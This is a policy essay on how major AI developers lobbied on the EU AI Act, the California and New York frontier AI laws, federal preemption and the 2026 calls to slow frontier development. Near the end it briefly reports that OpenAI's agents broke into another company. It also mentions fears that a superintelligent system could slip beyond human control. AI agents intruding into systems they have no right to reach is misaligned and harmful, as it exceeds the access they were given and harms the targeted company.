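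These motives can coexist in one company, and a sincerely worried company may still oppose a badly written bill. An endorsement is stronger evidence of sincerity when the bill would burden the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere company would endorse a transparency law that is easy to comply with 90 percent of the time, and a company that cared only about its image would do so 60 percent of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.5. If the bill would delay the company's products and the figures are 50 and 5 percent, an endorsement multiplies the odds by ten. Few of the bills that developers endorsed would have burdened them much, so most of these endorsements are weak evidence of sincerity.

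### The EU AI Act

OpenAI was lobbying EU officials before Altman testified in Washington. In September 2022, when the officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, the company sent them a paper that TIME published in June 2023. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work.

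In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing their use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI's argument had some merit, because the high-risk rules suited products like hiring software better than a model with thousands of uses. But a company that wanted a barrier against rivals should have welcomed expensive duties that start-ups would struggle to meet. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

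The EU AI Act nearly lost its foundation model rules in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, had argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also owned shares in the company. The three governments had their own reasons to protect European developers, so it is hard to say how much Mistral influenced them. In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed legislators who had heard it described as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

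The final Act kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case they must also meet stricter duties to test the model and report incidents. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers a year later, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

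In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show how they would meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing added fairly little to developers' obligations, since the Act binds them either way. Mistral had also joined other European companies that month in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.

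### California's SB 1047

The first serious American bill on frontier models was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers for violations.

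This was less than Altman had asked for in 2023, because developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. OpenAI still opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but Congress had not passed one, and that OpenAI had not criticised the bill's provisions.

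Kwon's argument for a federal law is reasonable, since a model trained in San Francisco can do harm in Ohio and the federal government has the intelligence agencies. But a state law would not have stopped Congress from passing a better one later. OpenAI's position is consistent with wanting one national rule, but also with public relations, since the company had supported stricter regulation before there was a bill.

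Meta and Google also objected. Meta mainly complained that a developer might be liable for what others did with an open model after modifying it. The bill allowed for large modifications by others, but Meta's business model gave it more to lose than most developers. Musk, whose company would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. He was one of the few owners of a large developer to support it before the vote.

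Anthropic's position changed. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, asking them to drop a proposed state agency and make the bill penalize companies mainly after harm occurred instead of enforcing detailed standards beforehand. Legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

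Anthropic may have been sincere in wanting these changes, since Amodei had worried that standards written before the science of testing was mature could be wrong. In his later account of the period, he adds that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic tradeoffs, an argument he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. But the changes also reduced Anthropic's legal exposure, and its lukewarm letter gave Newsom little reason to sign. Anthropic was more supportive than OpenAI, but its position was still far from the compulsory pre-release test that Amodei had described to the Senate.

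Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles IBM's case for regulating uses. The veto left California with no frontier safety law, and the next attempt required much less of developers.

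### Altman's return to the Senate

In 2023 Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to the summary accompanying Tech Policy Press' transcript, he called proposals that developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. The Washington Post described the remark as being about government approval before release.

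The two descriptions differ in how much of his earlier plan he was abandoning. Government approval before release is a licence, which he had brought up himself in 2023. A duty to vet models could also include the safety tests and independent audits he had listed for Kennedy. Under either description, he had reversed his position on at least one of his three rules.

Altman could reply that his earlier plan exempted less capable models, whereas a general approval scheme might cover every chatbot. But he was also unenthusiastic about the much milder idea of having NIST set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," he said. He later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", but any serious pre-release test would sometimes slow developers down.

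Microsoft's Smith, who in 2023 had called licences indispensable for some high-risk uses, testified beside Altman in 2025, and Tech Policy Press reports that the executives urged a hands-off approach. The politics had also changed since 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley were looking for rules to write. Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by attacking European regulation and Biden's executive order, and Trump was removing what he considered barriers to innovation. If evidence had changed Altman's view, one would expect him to explain why licensing had become a bad idea. The new politics and OpenAI's growing commercial stake explain the change more easily.

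### The transparency laws of 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to disclose their safety practices but dropped most of SB 1047's requirements for what those practices should be. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill originally forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

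| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the main duties** | More than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Write a safety plan, report incidents, withhold models with unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
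| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | None, because the amendments replaced this version | 1 January 2027 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, and Newsom signed the bill three weeks later. Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models, so complying would take little extra effort. The law would mainly stop Anthropic or a competitor from quietly giving up the practice. The endorsement is consistent with sincere concern, but also with a wish to make rivals do what Anthropic was already doing.

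In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or made a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have spared OpenAI from reporting similar information to several governments, and it would have let a voluntary federal agreement replace a state duty. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised it as a path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's law and repeated that they wanted a federal one.

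Meta's praise fits the public relations explanation, since it came after the bill was signed and required nothing of the company. The revenue thresholds count against the idea that the laws are a barrier to new competitors. Both laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups gain a small cost advantage over the companies that supported the laws.

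### The fight over state laws

Developers who wanted one national rule could get it through preemption, the legal term for Congress displacing state laws. Congress could replace those laws with a federal standard or displace them without putting much in their place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the freeze to federal broadband money. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from the many AI bills in state legislatures, and Google had asked for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to approve the freeze.

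Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year freeze. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and that the freeze could leave officials with no active oversight. He asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because Cruz and other supporters of the freeze voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. But the vote showed that several companies with large lobbying budgets could fail badly when they asked for ten years without rules.

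Republican leaders tried again within months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. Congress did not adopt it, and Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's.

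EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but pressure can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had decided the cases. EPIC said the new version removed important testing and safety requirements.

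In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people used them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

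Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft turned a federal floor, which lets states demand more than Congress does, into a ceiling, which forbids them to. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the June draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), the bill's duties vary with a developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports.

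As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By 19 November Trahan was calling for a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. That may be hard if one state requires faster reports and another requires more detailed ones. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the floor's chances there but not in the Senate or with the president.

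Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled state rules on earlier technologies and found that differences between state laws were rarely enough on their own to justify preemption. The industry also had to form a national market, with economies of scale that outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier training meets this test better than most uses of AI, because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. But the frontier laws of California and New York are now so similar that a company can largely comply with both by writing one document. The complaint about fifty conflicting rulebooks is stronger for rules on hiring, medicine or chatbots for children.

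In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic writes that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes something at least as strong as the company's own proposal. That proposal would let the government block dangerous releases and would set penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. States would stay free to act on child safety and consumer protection. Anthropic also wrote that the government needed more power to block releases than existing proposals in Congress would give it. Anthropic differs most clearly from the companies that backed the 2025 freeze in that it would rather keep several state laws than accept a weak national one.

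### What the companies spent

Federal disclosures show how much companies spent on registered lobbying. The totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so most of Meta's spending may have been unrelated to frontier safety.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| **Anthropic** | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | About $3.1 million |
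| **Meta** | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

Meta still spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI and Anthropic had each increased their spending more than tenfold in two years, from a very low base.

Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a group that wants a single national AI policy, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who together with his wife gave $25 million. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. OpenAI itself was not the donor, so its president's spending should be counted separately from its own. Still, the campaign made it clear to other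 legislators that sponsoring a similar bill could draw well-funded opposition.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was more than six times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in all of 2025. By the same month, Meta had committed $65 million to groups that back AI-friendly candidates in state elections. Those elections mattered for regulation because state legislators had written the only American laws on frontier AI.

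These donations are stronger evidence than statements, because the donors could have spent the money elsewhere. A donation shows what a company wants, but not why. Anthropic could have donated because it was sincerely worried, or because it had built its brand on safety and wanted rules that suited its methods.

### The calls of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei and Altman also said that independent experts should test powerful models before release. Sixteen months after his "disastrous" remark, Altman was again asking for something like the tests he had called for in 2023.

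Washington did not join the tech CEOs' call for regulation. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Senator Rick Scott of Florida asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it had not passed a budget.

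In a second Associated Press story, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggested that the companies could gain public favour before the midterm elections, an appealing image before they sold shares to the public, and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk again pushed aside existing dangers, such as AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

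The stock market explanation is weaker than it looks, because warning that a product may be too dangerous to release can make the product seem powerful but also gives investors reason to worry that a regulator might one day block it. Shoker's objection is more serious, since a company can sincerely worry about a future danger and still benefit when legislators neglect a present one.

The calls became more specific on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that he suggested developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.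 He also wanted officials to be able to block training or release. He argued for a statute on the grounds that, as in the competition game, only a law can bind every developer.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these limits as something AI laboratories would agree on. Such an agreement binds a company less than the law Amodei wanted. Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much smarter than people a model is.

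Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for an international pact on human control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". In the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies signed the voluntary Accord, but VandeHei and Allen observe that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture, arguing that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but Anthropic's June framework covered only the largest developers. If Amodei kept that limit, the businesses Sacks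 was worried about would be exempt. A wait of two or three months would also hurt the company with the newest model most, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic.

Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies believe the warnings. VandeHei and Allen cite their colleague Madison Mills's report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed preliminary training of its next model by six weeks. Such a delay costs more than writing an essay, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how long it would otherwise have waited.

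### What each company's record suggests

A wish for one mild national rule, along with a good deal of public relations, best explains OpenAI's record. It lobbied to lighten Europe's rules, opposed a California bill weaker than its own 2023 proposal, and asked for relief from state laws. Its support for strict rules was strongest in 2023, when Congress was sympathetic, and weakest when Cruz was chair. Altman's call for oversight in autumn 2026 fits this pattern less well, because it went against the president's wishes. It also came just after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. A real change of mind is possible, but OpenAI has yet to support a binding bill that would delay one of its models.

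Meta has the most consistent record. It was never really among the companies that asked to be regulated, and it opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and spent heavily on state elections. Because Meta mostly resisted rules, none of the four explanations is necessary, except that its praise for SB 53 after the governor signed it looks like public relations.

Google also resisted licensing from the start and has consistently preferred light national rules. It objected to SB 1047, supported federal preemption, and signed the European code while complaining that the code might slow Europe down. Hassabis has long expressed more concern than Google does in its policy papers, so his statements are a better guide to his own views than to the company's.

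Microsoft looks more like OpenAI. It published the most detailed licensing plan of 2023, including licences for data centres of the kind it owned, which made it the strongest case for the explanation that developers wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors. But a company that wanted the barrier should have kept asking for it, and by 2025 Smith was urging a hands-off approach. The same objection applies to the accusation against OpenAI, since neither company fought for the costly licences that were supposed to protect it.

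Mistral opposed strict rules when it was a small challenger, as the theory that regulation creates barriers to entry would predict. The positions of Musk and xAI are harder to explain. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have somewhat disadvantaged his own company, and xAI accepted Europe's safety chapter but sued over Colorado's law. Musk may favour rules about catastrophe and dislike rules about discrimination. With so few cases, personal rivalry with OpenAI is also a possible explanation.

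Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better than any other developer's. It opposed the ten-year freeze, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and by 2026 was asking for the government to have the power to block its releases. However, it also helped soften SB 1047, and the laws it endorsed mostly required what it already did. Still, its requests have become stricter over time, whereas a company seeking only a mild national rule would probably have stopped at asking for transparency. Congress has not yet offered a bill that would create the power to block releases, so it is not known whether Anthropic would support the actual text of one.
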